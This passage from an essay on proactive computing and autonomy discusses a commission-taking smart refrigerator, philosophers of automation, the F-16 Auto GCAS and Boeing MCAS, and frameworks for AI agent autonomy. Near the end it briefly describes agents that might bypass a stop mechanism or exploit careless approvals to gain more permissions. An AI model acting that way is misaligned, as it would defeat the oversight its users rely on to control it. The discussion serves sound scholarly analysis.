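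The strictest of the four conceptions is the only one under which the milk violates autonomy merely because nobody requested it. The commission violates autonomy under all four, assuming, as seems natural, that Nadia would have refused it. The second premise of the numbered argument therefore depends on the only conception that cannot explain why the commission is worse than the milk.

### How a helpful device can take control away

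Even a device that its owner wants can leave her with less control. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2006) examined how this happens with ambient intelligence, a plan to fill homes and workplaces with small networked computers that recognise people and respond to their needs. Philips Research first proposed the plan in 1999, and Brey counted proactive computing among its foundations. He saw a paradox in the promise that people would gain control by handing it to machines.

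He thought they could gain it in three ways. A device can make the surroundings easier to command, as when a stereo starts at the snap of a finger. It can give people detailed information that helps them act more successfully. Or it can do what they want without their having to do anything at all, which is the proactive case. Against these he set four ways of losing control:

- The device misreads the person or the situation and does something she doesn't want.
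- It does what she wants in the end, but only after she has corrected it or worked around it. Brey added that overruling a machine with a reputation for knowing best can be psychologically uncomfortable.
- It serves someone else's interests along with hers. His most extreme example came from the consultancy Accenture, which imagined a Barbie doll that would buy its own clothes with a child's pocket money, possibly without the child knowing.
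- Other people use the information it collects to influence or harm her.

Better engineering can reduce the misreadings and some of the bother, but not the conflict between the user's interests and the seller's. That conflict may grow as the device improves, because a device that users trust is worth more to a seller. Brey believed that designers could in principle build devices that served only their users, but doubted they would, because the hope of new ways to sell things was driving much of the development.

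#### Berlin's two freedoms

Brey connected these gains and losses to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin defined negative freedom as the absence of interference by other people and positive freedom as being one's own master. Brey gave both definitions correctly, but then more or less swapped them by linking positive freedom with control over the environment and negative freedom with control over one's own thoughts. His conclusion that ambient intelligence can limit negative freedom "by pretending to know what our needs are" is a point about positive freedom in Berlin's terms.

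Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom helps with the refrigerator. He counted only interference by human beings as a loss of negative freedom, so someone who can't jump ten feet in the air has not lost any. If the refrigerator misjudges how much milk is left, Nadia is inconvenienced, but nobody has interfered with her. When it buys from the shop that pays its maker, people at the company have used it to interfere in her affairs. And if she gradually stops asking herself what she would like to eat, because the refrigerator always supplies an answer, she loses positive freedom, even though nobody has stopped her doing anything.

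#### Too dull or too clever

Brey also posed a dilemma. A "half-witted" device will often act against its user's wishes. A "super smart" one may nearly always guess them correctly, but by calculations too complicated for anyone to explain. If it orders two hundred bottles of Chardonnay for a man who doesn't think he wants them, he must distrust either the machine or himself, and Brey thought the man would lose control either way.

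The first half of the dilemma rested partly on the AI of 2006, which is long out of date. Brey's other reason, that people often don't know what they want and their preferences change, holds up better. The second half is harder to dismiss because a more capable device makes the problem worse.

There are other possibilities, though. A refrigerator needs very little information about Nadia to detect an empty carton, and it doesn't need more if it acts on nothing else. It can also ask her when it isn't sure, as with the two hundred bottles. The dilemma applies mainly to devices that act on broad assumptions about what someone wants without checking with her, and designers can choose not to build those. People also rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, and they don't obviously lose their autonomy as long as they can question the doctor and go elsewhere.

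### Decisions that should stay with a person

Even if autonomy doesn't require people to make every decision, there may still be some they should keep for themselves. Moor, writing when the best-known decision-making computer played draughts, thought the first question was whether a computer was competent to make the decision. A record of results is enough to judge competence when standards are clear, as in picking winning horses, but the reasons behind a decision matter more when standards are fuzzy, as in choosing a career or a treatment. He cited MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could state the rules it had applied. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

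Moor did not think competence was enough to justify letting a computer make a decision, but he also rejected three limits on what computers may decide. The first would reserve for people any decision they want to make. He replied that if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives, people's wish to make those decisions should give way. The second would reserve for people any decision they make better than computers, but he thought it might be right to accept slightly worse decisions to spare people dangerous or deadening work. The third would forbid computers to make decisions that people cannot override. He thought that if computers drove much more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever somebody took over, it would be better not to let anyone take over.

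The only permanent limit he accepted was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these goals and values, so if a computer changed them, people would have no standard left for checking it. He thought this limit would restrict computers very little.

Moor's rule may restrict proactive systems a great deal, because people settle their priorities partly through everyday choices. The refrigerator's summer diet puts health above pleasure in Nadia's kitchen every week. Moor could answer that human designers chose this ranking and the software only applies it, so no computer has decided anything basic. That is true, but the ranking still isn't Nadia's. His rule protects people from having their values set by machines, but it doesn't stop one person from setting another's values through a machine, which is the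 more pressing problem with a refrigerator.

#### Keeping an eye on the expert

In *Computers in control* (1999), Arthur Kuflik considered two complaints against letting computers run more of our lives. One is that fallible people cannot escape their own fallibility by building machines. He quoted an engineer on a 100-line module of code that had 38 million possible paths, far too many to test. He also described the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave a Texas patient a fatal overdose after an operator corrected a mistyped command. A technician reportedly denied that the machine could have burned the patient. Kuflik concluded that the staff should have been ready to believe the patient and shut the machine down.

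This complaint is a matter of degree, because human operators are unreliable too, and in some jobs they are less reliable than the software. Kuflik accepted this and granted for most of his argument that the computers might be more reliable.

The other complaint is that some activities are worthwhile only if people do them themselves, and it applies even to a perfect machine. Kuflik imagined a service called Gift-Perfect, which would hold information about everyone its customer loved. Given a few words such as "birthday gift for Mom", it would choose a present she would like and send it. The presents would be excellent, but much of the point of giving them would be lost. Similarly, people who enjoy crosswords don't want a computer to finish them.

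It is hard to say which things a person needs to control to be autonomous. Planning the week's meals is a way of looking after the family for one person and a chore for another, so no list drawn up in advance will suit both. This suggests that each person should be able to decide which tasks she hands over, even if she then decides nothing about how the machine carries them out.

Kuflik concluded that people may defer to a better judge, human or computer, but may not give up what he called background oversight. They must check from time to time that the expert is still doing what they trusted it to do, and be ready to withdraw that trust. The strongest case against him is Moor's example of driving computers, where human intervention kills people. Kuflik replied that the power to take over in the moment is different from the power to review the whole arrangement later. Society might sensibly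 remove the steering wheel, but it would still have to be free to review the accident figures. He suspected that Moor would agree, since Moor also thought that people had a continuing responsibility to ask whether a computer was competent and worth using.

That answers Moor, but it puts a heavy demand on Nadia. She can notice low-fat milk, but she can't review a commission that doesn't appear on her receipts, and she may not have the time or skill to review anything more complicated. If oversight is a condition of autonomy, the device's makers must give her the means to oversee it.

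#### Being of use

In *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (2001), James Lenman was more interested in what remains for people to do than in who holds power over the machines. He told a story in which computers take over composing, science, conversation and sex, each time supplying something at least as good as the original. By the end no people are left, because nobody could be bothered to have children. He argued that many goods get their value partly from their human source. For example, a computer can produce the words of a friend who is pleased about a pay rise without being pleased itself.

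Lenman also thought that people need to contribute and not merely receive. He compared an economy that leaves some people out to a dinner party where every guest has cooked something except one. That guest eats as well as the others but still has reason to feel uncomfortable.

Lenman himself raised the best objection, which is that a car is just a car and it seems not to matter whether people or robots built it. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick on his essay go further and suggest that machines may be better than people for waste disposal, cleaning and personal hygiene, where people sometimes need help but would rather not have another human around. Lenman replied that we should consider everything a society produces as a whole, because it would matter if some people had no part in making anything, even if it might not matter who makes the cars.

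The reply is good, but it makes Lenman's argument nearly useless for judging a particular device, because Nadia can leave the milk to the refrigerator and still contribute in many other ways. The argument is also about meaning and belonging, and only indirectly about autonomy. Someone could freely choose a life in which machines did everything for her, even though Lenman would think she had chosen badly.

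### What people will pay to decide

Moor, Kuflik and Lenman all tried to identify decisions that matter for some reason beyond the value of deciding itself. People may also value deciding for themselves even when no such reason applies. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment designed to measure this.

They put people in pairs and gave one member of each pair, the principal, the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to put into the chosen one. Effort cost money but raised the chance that the project would pay off. The principal had to name the minimum effort the partner would have to make for the principal to hand over this right. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive, and each amounted to a gamble with known prizes and odds.

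Later the same people priced the same two gambles with no decision attached. On average, they valued the gamble they had demanded for giving up the decision about 17% more than the one they got by keeping it. If they had cared only about the money, the two prices should have matched. Because each person priced both gambles, an ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the gap.

*On the economic value of decision rights (2023)*, a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, examined why people value decision rights for their own sake. People who did so tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, where they stood to lose money, for not having others interfere. A dislike of paternalism, of being overruled for one's own good, played no significant part.

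These results give some support to the strictest conception of autonomy. People seem to mind losing a decision even when it concerns something as impersonal as a laboratory project, so a designer who says Nadia loses nothing because she gets the milk she would have ordered anyway may be wrong. However, the principals were giving up the decision to another person, who had their own interests. People might feel differently about giving it up to a machine, though perhaps not if the machine worked for a shop.

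The fact that people value making their own decisions does not by itself show that they have a moral right to make them. People would also pay to win arguments or have the window seat, and that does not give them a right to either. Autonomy can also matter more than people will pay for it. Someone raised to expect no say in her own life might demand nothing for giving up her autonomy, and she would still have a claim to it. If the figure does bear on the numbered argument, it counts against the first premise. The principals wanted compensation for losing the decision, but they named terms on which they would give it up, so they treated deciding for themselves as one good among others, which a sufficiently better result could outweigh.

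## Whether leaving the loop means losing control

Nadia may not need to approve every carton of milk to run her own life, but what control does she have left once the refrigerator acts without her? The numbered argument depends on the assumption that she has none, because anything a person doesn't decide at the time counts as outside their control. One problem is that some decisions must be made faster than any person can make them.

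A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and reach the brake, the car travels about 42 metres before it starts to slow. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by about 8 metres per second each second, so it needs another 48 metres to stop. Suppose a lorry has shed its load 60 metres ahead. The driver brakes as fast as they can and still hits the load at about 79 km/h. An automatic system that starts braking after a fifth of a second stops the car about six metres before the load.

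If the system had to ask permission, the driver would have to notice the question, understand it and answer, which takes at least as long as noticing the load and braking. The system would start braking no sooner than the driver would alone, so in cases like this asking first amounts to not acting. If the driver is to have any control over what the system does, they or somebody else must exercise it at another time.

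### Strong and weak proactivity

In *Ethics of Living Technology*, Mäyrä and Vadén (2004) considered what that control might look like in a home and distinguished two interpretations of Tennenhouse's proposal. Strong proactivity is meant to take people out of the loop altogether, using invisible technology that manages itself. With weak proactivity, the system does nearly everything alone, but people can still find out what it is doing and change it. They don't have to watch it constantly, and the system can alert them.

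The weak version therefore requires both awareness and control. They used "awareness" to mean that users know what the system can do and what state it is in. Most of this knowledge can stay in the background, like a driver's knowledge of the gears, as long as users can recall it when something goes wrong. They used "control" to mean that people have options for influencing the system, which they can use when they want and otherwise ignore.

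The two requirements are hard to satisfy together. A system that needs too much controlling keeps interrupting people and has little advantage over an ordinary device, while one that offers too little control makes people stop feeling at home in their own homes. Mäyrä and Vadén suggested that the device should make *what* it does and *how* obvious, and leave *why* to people. For example, the heating could show that it has turned itself down because the house is empty, without trying to infer why everyone went out.

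They preferred weak proactivity "for the time being", partly because they thought the strong version would need an artificial intelligence as capable as a person. That reason is much weaker now than it was in 2004. Their other reason, which has held up better, was that the more a system does alone, the worse the consequences when it fails, so people should demand more of it before they accept it.

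Their medical example is less convincing. They classed an automatic insulin pump as strong proactivity and a device that reminds patients to take their medicine as weak. But a pump that displays its doses and has a stop button gives the patient awareness and control, so it is weak by their own definition. The reminder is barely proactive, since the patient still takes every dose. They confuse how much a machine does with how much a person can know about it and change it, and the same confusion makes leaving the loop look like losing control.

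They also saw that the person who controls a system is not always the person it acts on. If sensors and automatic devices let a frail woman go on living alone, her relatives, friends and a care organisation may share supervision of the equipment. This may be the only arrangement that keeps her out of a nursing home. But her family then controls the system, and could do so even if she had no idea how it worked.

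### Control through reasons and responsibility

The most developed account of how people can keep control without constantly making decisions came from a debate about weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but nobody had explained in detail what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

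They began by arguing that a person can be in the loop without being in control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every action, but may have no information on which to base a refusal. They then borrowed a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control their actions when the process that produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia does not meet the first condition, because the fear would keep them indoors even if a neighbour outside needed rescuing. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but does not meet the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

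Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for machines.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The condition concerns what the system would do if things were different, so a good record isn't enough to meet it. For example, a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies seemed to do it very well, but it was checking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, an emergency braking system that stops the car for a child must also let the car keep going if a carrier bag blows across the road, because the driver would have no reason to stop for the bag.

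The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone means well, nobody has meaningful control, because neither group meets both requirements.

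Neither condition requires a person to decide at the moment of action. A car's designers can meet the tracing condition years before the car brakes. On this account, leaving the loop doesn't have to mean losing *human* control.

But the account helps less with the numbered argument, which was about the *user's* control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed the reasons a system tracks to be those of designers, lawmakers or other people instead of its user. Nadia's refrigerator tracks its maker's reasons closely when it moves her orders to the shop that pays a commission, and a manager at the company presumably understands exactly what it does. They could reply that the relevant reasons in Nadia's kitchen are hers. That seems right, but it depends on a judgement about whose reasons ought to count, which their definition leaves open. They acknowledged this and added that a system can be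 under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Their account shows how someone can remain responsible for a machine, but whether the affected person keeps any control depends on more practical arrangements.

### Four substitutes for asking

Four arrangements can replace asking a person each time. Each gives the person some control but fails in fairly predictable conditions.

- Prior consent fails if the person couldn't foresee what it would cover, as seems to have happened with Matt Robb and Muse. It also fails if the system's policy changes afterwards, and it never covers anyone except the person who gave it.
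- Notice means telling people what a system can do, what it is doing or what it has just done. It fails if it comes too late to use, if people get so many notices that they stop reading them, or if they can do nothing about what they learn.
- An override lets a person stop or reverse an action while it is happening. It fails if the person is unconscious, too slow or unaware that the override exists. It also fails if the system starts again as soon as the person lets go.
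- Reversal afterwards puts things back as they were. It works for a mistaken grocery order. It fails for a death, for an address that a stranger has already read, and for a buyer's wasted evening. It can also fail more quietly, when undoing the action takes so much effort that people put up with it.

The four fail in different conditions, so one can often make up for another. When the refrigerator orders the wrong butter, Nadia has time to notice and can send it back, so it hardly matters that she never agreed to that brand. The owner of an implanted defibrillator can neither stop a shock nor undo it, so control depends almost entirely on prior consent. If an action is slow and can't be undone, such as giving out a home address, asking first is better than any of the four, and there is usually time to ask.

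Strangers are the hardest case because usually only notice and reversal are available to them, and only if the designer provides for people who are not customers. Muse could have told the keyboard's buyer that a machine was answering and that no person had confirmed the pickup.

### Two automatic systems in aircraft

These details matter a great deal. Of two systems that take over an aircraft's controls without the pilot's approval, one has saved at least 13 pilots and the other contributed to crashes that killed 346 people.

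#### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots often die by flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Tight turns can drain the blood from a pilot's brain, and pilots also lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the US Air Force's accident records in 2003. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or could not react, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

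The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb and hands back control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system waits until the last instant to take over and that pilots can override it.

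Its designers gave it three rules in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, which includes never pushing the aircraft or the pilot beyond their limits. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. With this order, the designers accepted some risk of a crash to avoid disturbing a pilot who knows what they are doing. If the system took control whenever a pilot flew low, it would take over much of the flying, and pilots would have good reason to switch it off.

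In one training flight, a student passed out in a turn of more than eight times the normal force of gravity. The jet dropped from above three miles to below 4,400 feet, and Airman Magazine reports that he had less than four seconds to live when the jet rolled upright and climbed. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, couldn't tell whether the student or the system had recovered the jet. They worked that out later from a recording.

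In December 2026, JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reported the manufacturer's count of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. The Air Force had predicted that the system would save ten lives over the remaining service of the whole F-16 fleet. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The figures come from organisations that built the system, and a count of rescues leaves out any flight on which it intervened needlessly. The tests give some reassurance on that point, with 1,670 automatic climbs over 103 flights and no failures. An unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground would also very probably have died without the system.

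NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, noted that pilots are adamant about having final authority. The override gives them that authority while they are conscious. It was useless to the student who passed out, which is why the system's narrow policy matters so much. While he was unconscious, the system did only what nearly any pilot would have wanted. He may not have fully consented, since air forces don't usually let trainees choose their equipment.

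#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, also changed an aircraft's pitch without a command from the pilots. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

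MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again about five seconds after they let go. Pulling back hard on the column had stopped automatic stabiliser movement on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. To stop it for good, pilots had to recognise the problem as a stabiliser fault and flip two cutout switches between their seats.

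Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the regulator's agreement, so before the first accident most pilots had never heard of it. In October 2018 the captain of Lion Air flight 610 countered the system more than twenty times before handing the controls to his first officer. The aircraft hit the sea soon afterwards, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the same aircraft had had the same fault the day before. The crew on that earlier flight flipped the cutout switches and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

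Boeing then told airlines about the system. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) disclosed that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Pilots nominally had an override, but it depended on their recognizing the problem faster than the test pilot had.

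#### Why the difference matters

Pilots stayed in control with Auto GCAS but not with MCAS. Both systems took over the controls without a pilot's decision and both had an override, so neither feature explains the difference. Pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash, and it kept counteracting their inputs after they had made their intentions clear, whereas Auto GCAS acts once and then returns control to the pilot.

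Speed doesn't explain the difference either. MCAS moved the stabiliser over several seconds, and Boeing had years to tell pilots about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that pilots have a duty to check that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers therefore have a duty to make the check possible. Pilots couldn't check MCAS because the manual didn't mention it.

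Before regulators let the aircraft fly again in the United States in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each event, and never push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator. The new version still acts without the pilots' approval, but the changes gave them back some control, so the lack of approval was not what had taken that control away.

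The comparison leaves out the passengers, who had no notice, no override and no way to undo anything on either version of the 737 MAX. But they are in much the same position when a human pilot flies, so MCAS did not take away any power to decide that they would otherwise have had.

### People in the loop who control very little

If a person can be in control without deciding each action, they may also approve every action and still control almost nothing.

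The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it. They then leave people to do the parts they couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over if it fails. But even well-motivated people can't keep up close attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who rarely run the process by hand also lose the skill, and then need it suddenly when something unusual goes wrong. And if a computer makes better decisions than its operator, the operator has no good way to tell when it has made a bad one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

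More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop, but a fall of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

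Pilots have a similar problem. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports an American safety committee's warning that heavy reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain, the kind of accident that Auto GCAS prevents. An autopilot does the routine flying and leaves the emergency to a pilot who is out of practice, whereas Auto GCAS leaves the routine flying to the pilot and steps in only when it is almost too late for the pilot to recover. A pilot who relies on an autopilot may therefore have more formal authority in an emergency than one with Auto GCAS, but less ability to use it.

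Ben Green examined the same weakness in government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Public agencies use algorithms to help decide, for example, who gets benefits and who waits for trial in jail. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others direct officials to use their discretion or require their involvement to be meaningful. Drawing on experimental research, Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

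Green's more worrying claim was that such policies can do harm even when everyone follows them. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that an official has the final word, and then blame the official when it goes wrong. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence first that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can really oversee it. The public would then have a chance to review the proposal before the agency goes ahead.

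Human judgement can still be useful despite these findings. In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the false alarm by checking one warning system against another. They had a separate source of information, enough time to consult it, and permission to reject the computers' warning. The official who sees only a risk score and an approval button has none of these. Putting such an official in the loop would meet the numbered argument's requirement for a human decision, but it would add very little to anyone's control.

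### AI agents that act unprompted

The missile alarm is one of the examples in Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which makes the best-known recent case against leaving machines unsupervised. The four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ranked AI agents by how much the model controls:

1. The model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next.
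2. It chooses between paths that programmers have laid down.
3. It chooses which tool to use, and how.
4. It decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues called an agent fully autonomous if it could write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They mainly argue that risk grows as people hand over control. At lower levels of autonomy, developers know which functions an agent can call, so they can limit it, for instance by blocking it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own functions might create a route nobody thought to block, or bypass the mechanism meant to stop it. Small errors can also compound over many steps. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify these dangers.

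The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the researchers did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy caused harm. They collected statements about agents from research, surveys, marketing and news reports, then reasoned about how greater autonomy would affect 14 values. For five of the values, including efficiency and sustainability, they expected both benefits and risks to grow.

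Some researchers object that fully independent agents would help us understand human intelligence, or correct human errors and irrationality. Others hope that an artificial general intelligence, one able to do most of what people can do, would help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues replied that even such a system should leave people some control. This is reasonable, since nobody has shown that solving those problems would require giving up the ability to stop the machine.

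A more serious problem is that writing code is a poor measure of whether people have lost control. A programming agent may write and run hundreds of lines inside a sealed test environment, with a person reviewing the result before anyone uses it. A much simpler program limited to fixed tools could empty a bank account overnight. The words "beyond predefined constraints" help, but they make the test depend on the agent's constraints rather than on what it can write. The choice of definition also affects whether fully autonomous agents count as already in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats an earlier paper's statement that they are not yet in operation, although agents that write and run code are now everyday tools.

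#### Independence as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, addressed this difficulty by separating what an agent is able to do from how far it acts without its user. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, and a program that only does sums can run all night unwatched. They defined five levels by the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps when called on.
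- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise intervene.

They imagined the same agent writing the same economic report at each level. It would ask a user acting as a consultant what the report needed to cover. For a user acting as an approver, it would choose a format and ask for confirmation, so it would consult the approver only after making most of the decisions.

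Feng and colleagues accepted that the risks of an agent with only an observer may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues, they thought such an agent could be justified in two situations: when the information is so complicated that people's interventions would make the result worse, and when the agent works in a closed environment where nothing it does can affect the outside world. The closed environment is the safer justification, provided it really is closed. The argument from complexity has the problem Bainbridge identified, because people who can't follow the work will also struggle to know when to press the off switch.

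They also recognized that approvals can be a weak safeguard, since users who lose interest may approve things without reading them, and an agent with aims of its own could exploit this to gain more and more permissions. They pointed out that an agent that could earn money once its user tapped "approve" would pose much the same risks as one that could earn money alone. To keep developers honest, they proposed that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew a certificate if they gave the agent new tools or used it in a new setting. This would address one way prior consent fails, because an agent's abilities could not grow beyond what its user had agreed to without somebody checking.

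*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But the levels measure how involved a "user" is, and Feng and colleagues allowed a user to be another AI. In a chain of agents that approve one another's work, every agent could have an approver without any person being involved. The levels also don't account for people who are affected by an agent but never made a request.

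Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether anyone should build agents that nobody directs, but neither group thinks a person must decide every action. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable overrides and favour agents over which people keep some control. Their argument is therefore against strong proactivity and does not support rejecting the weak kind as well.

#### What happens when assistants speak up

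In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers try three versions of an AI assistant. One waited for a prompt, one offered help unasked, and one offered help unasked while showing where it was working and what it was attending to. The programmers were more efficient with unprompted help than with the version that waited, but the help also disrupted their work. Showing what the assistant was doing reduced the disruption and made the programmers more aware of the assistant, which fits Mäyrä and Vadén's claim that awareness makes a proactive system easier to live with. Concerns about control and about understanding the resulting code remained.

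The timing of suggestions matters too. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant intervened 229 times to suggest improvements to their code. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions made at a natural break, such as just after they had saved a finished piece of work, and dismissed 62% of those made in the middle of a task. They took about 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for help they had asked for.

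Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, found a drawback to proactive help that better timing may not remove. In two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, they asked people to imagine receiving help at work. Unrequested help threatened people's sense of competence more than help they had requested, and made them less willing to accept it or use the assistant again. In the first experiment, participants also found help from an AI more threatening than help from a human colleague. These were reactions to written scenarios, and people may get used to a real assistant that is often right.

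The two programming studies are small, and their participants could easily ignore a bad suggestion. These studies are therefore better evidence about annoyance than about control over an agent that sends messages or spends money. A more useful experiment for those actions would give people an agent that sometimes does the wrong thing and measure how often they notice in time to stop it.

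## Whether accepted authority answers the argument

Prior consent, notice and overrides can give people some control over machines that act without asking. But people also live with many rules and signals they have hardly any control over, and mostly they don't feel wronged by them. A driver stops at a red light at three in the morning with no other car in sight. Nobody asked her where to put the light or when it should change, yet few people would say the light violates her autonomy.

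This suggests a reply to the numbered argument, which can be called the ordered-society argument:

1. Laws, police officers and traffic signals direct people every day without consulting them each time.
2. This does not violate their autonomy.
3. As far as autonomy is concerned, a proactive machine that acts without consulting people treats them no differently.
4. So a proactive machine need not violate their autonomy either.

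The conclusion that proactive machines need not violate autonomy allows that some may, as some laws do. But it would be enough to refute the claim that proactive computing is *inherently* unethical.

The comparison is also close because some traffic signals are proactive systems. At many junctions, a wire loop under the road detects waiting cars, and a controller sets which queue gets the next green light and for how long. Anyone who accepts such a signal already accepts a machine that directs people without being asked to.

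### Wolff's objection

The fact that people accept the red light doesn't show that it respects their autonomy, because they may be wrong to accept it. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought they were. His *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. To obey, in his sense, is to do what someone says *because they say it*. But in his view, autonomous people have a duty to take responsibility for what they do, so they must make up their own minds. They may do what an official tells them, but never simply because the official has told them. Wolff concluded that the authority states claim is incompatible with their citizens' autonomy. The only exception he allowed was a direct democracy in which every citizen had voted for every law.

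If he was right, the ordered-society argument backfires. It shows only that machines do to people what governments were already doing wrongly.

Wolff accepted that people can have good reasons to do what an authority tells them. He imagined a sinking ship on which the captain is giving orders about the lifeboats. A passenger may decide to do as the captain says because disobeying would cause confusion and harm everyone. Wolff said she is then acting on her own judgement rather than obeying. This concession makes his objection much weaker against machines. A family that finds its heating controller reliable and leaves it switched on has made a judgement much like the passenger's. His objection would apply only if they deferred to the controller because they thought it had a right to their obedience, and hardly anyone thinks a heating controller has that right.

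His standard is also very demanding. Someone who promised to help a friend move house may turn up mainly because she promised, without reconsidering whether that is the best use of her time. It would be odd to say that she loses her autonomy by keeping her word.

Besides, Wolff's argument is about commands, and most proactive machines don't command anybody. A defibrillator delivers a shock and a refrigerator buys milk, but nobody obeys either of them. The conflict he described arises mainly with machines that tell people what to do, such as a warehouse system that sends workers to one shelf after another. However, this point also counts against the ordered-society argument, which assumes that acting on people is no different from directing them. (People can at least disobey a direction.)

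### Obedience and the right to it

Wolff was right that acceptance alone proves very little. Political philosophers distinguish de facto authority, the fact that people obey, from legitimate authority, the right to direct them. An occupying army can have de facto authority over a town for years without having the right to direct its people.

Machines easily acquire de facto authority. Goujon warned in *Ambient Intelligence Technology* that systems which decide without direct human supervision put the technical system "in a position of authority". He thought the existing ethics of computing, which was about how people use computers, would be inadequate for computers that make decisions. His phrase describes the position such a system holds, not whether it has a right to hold it.

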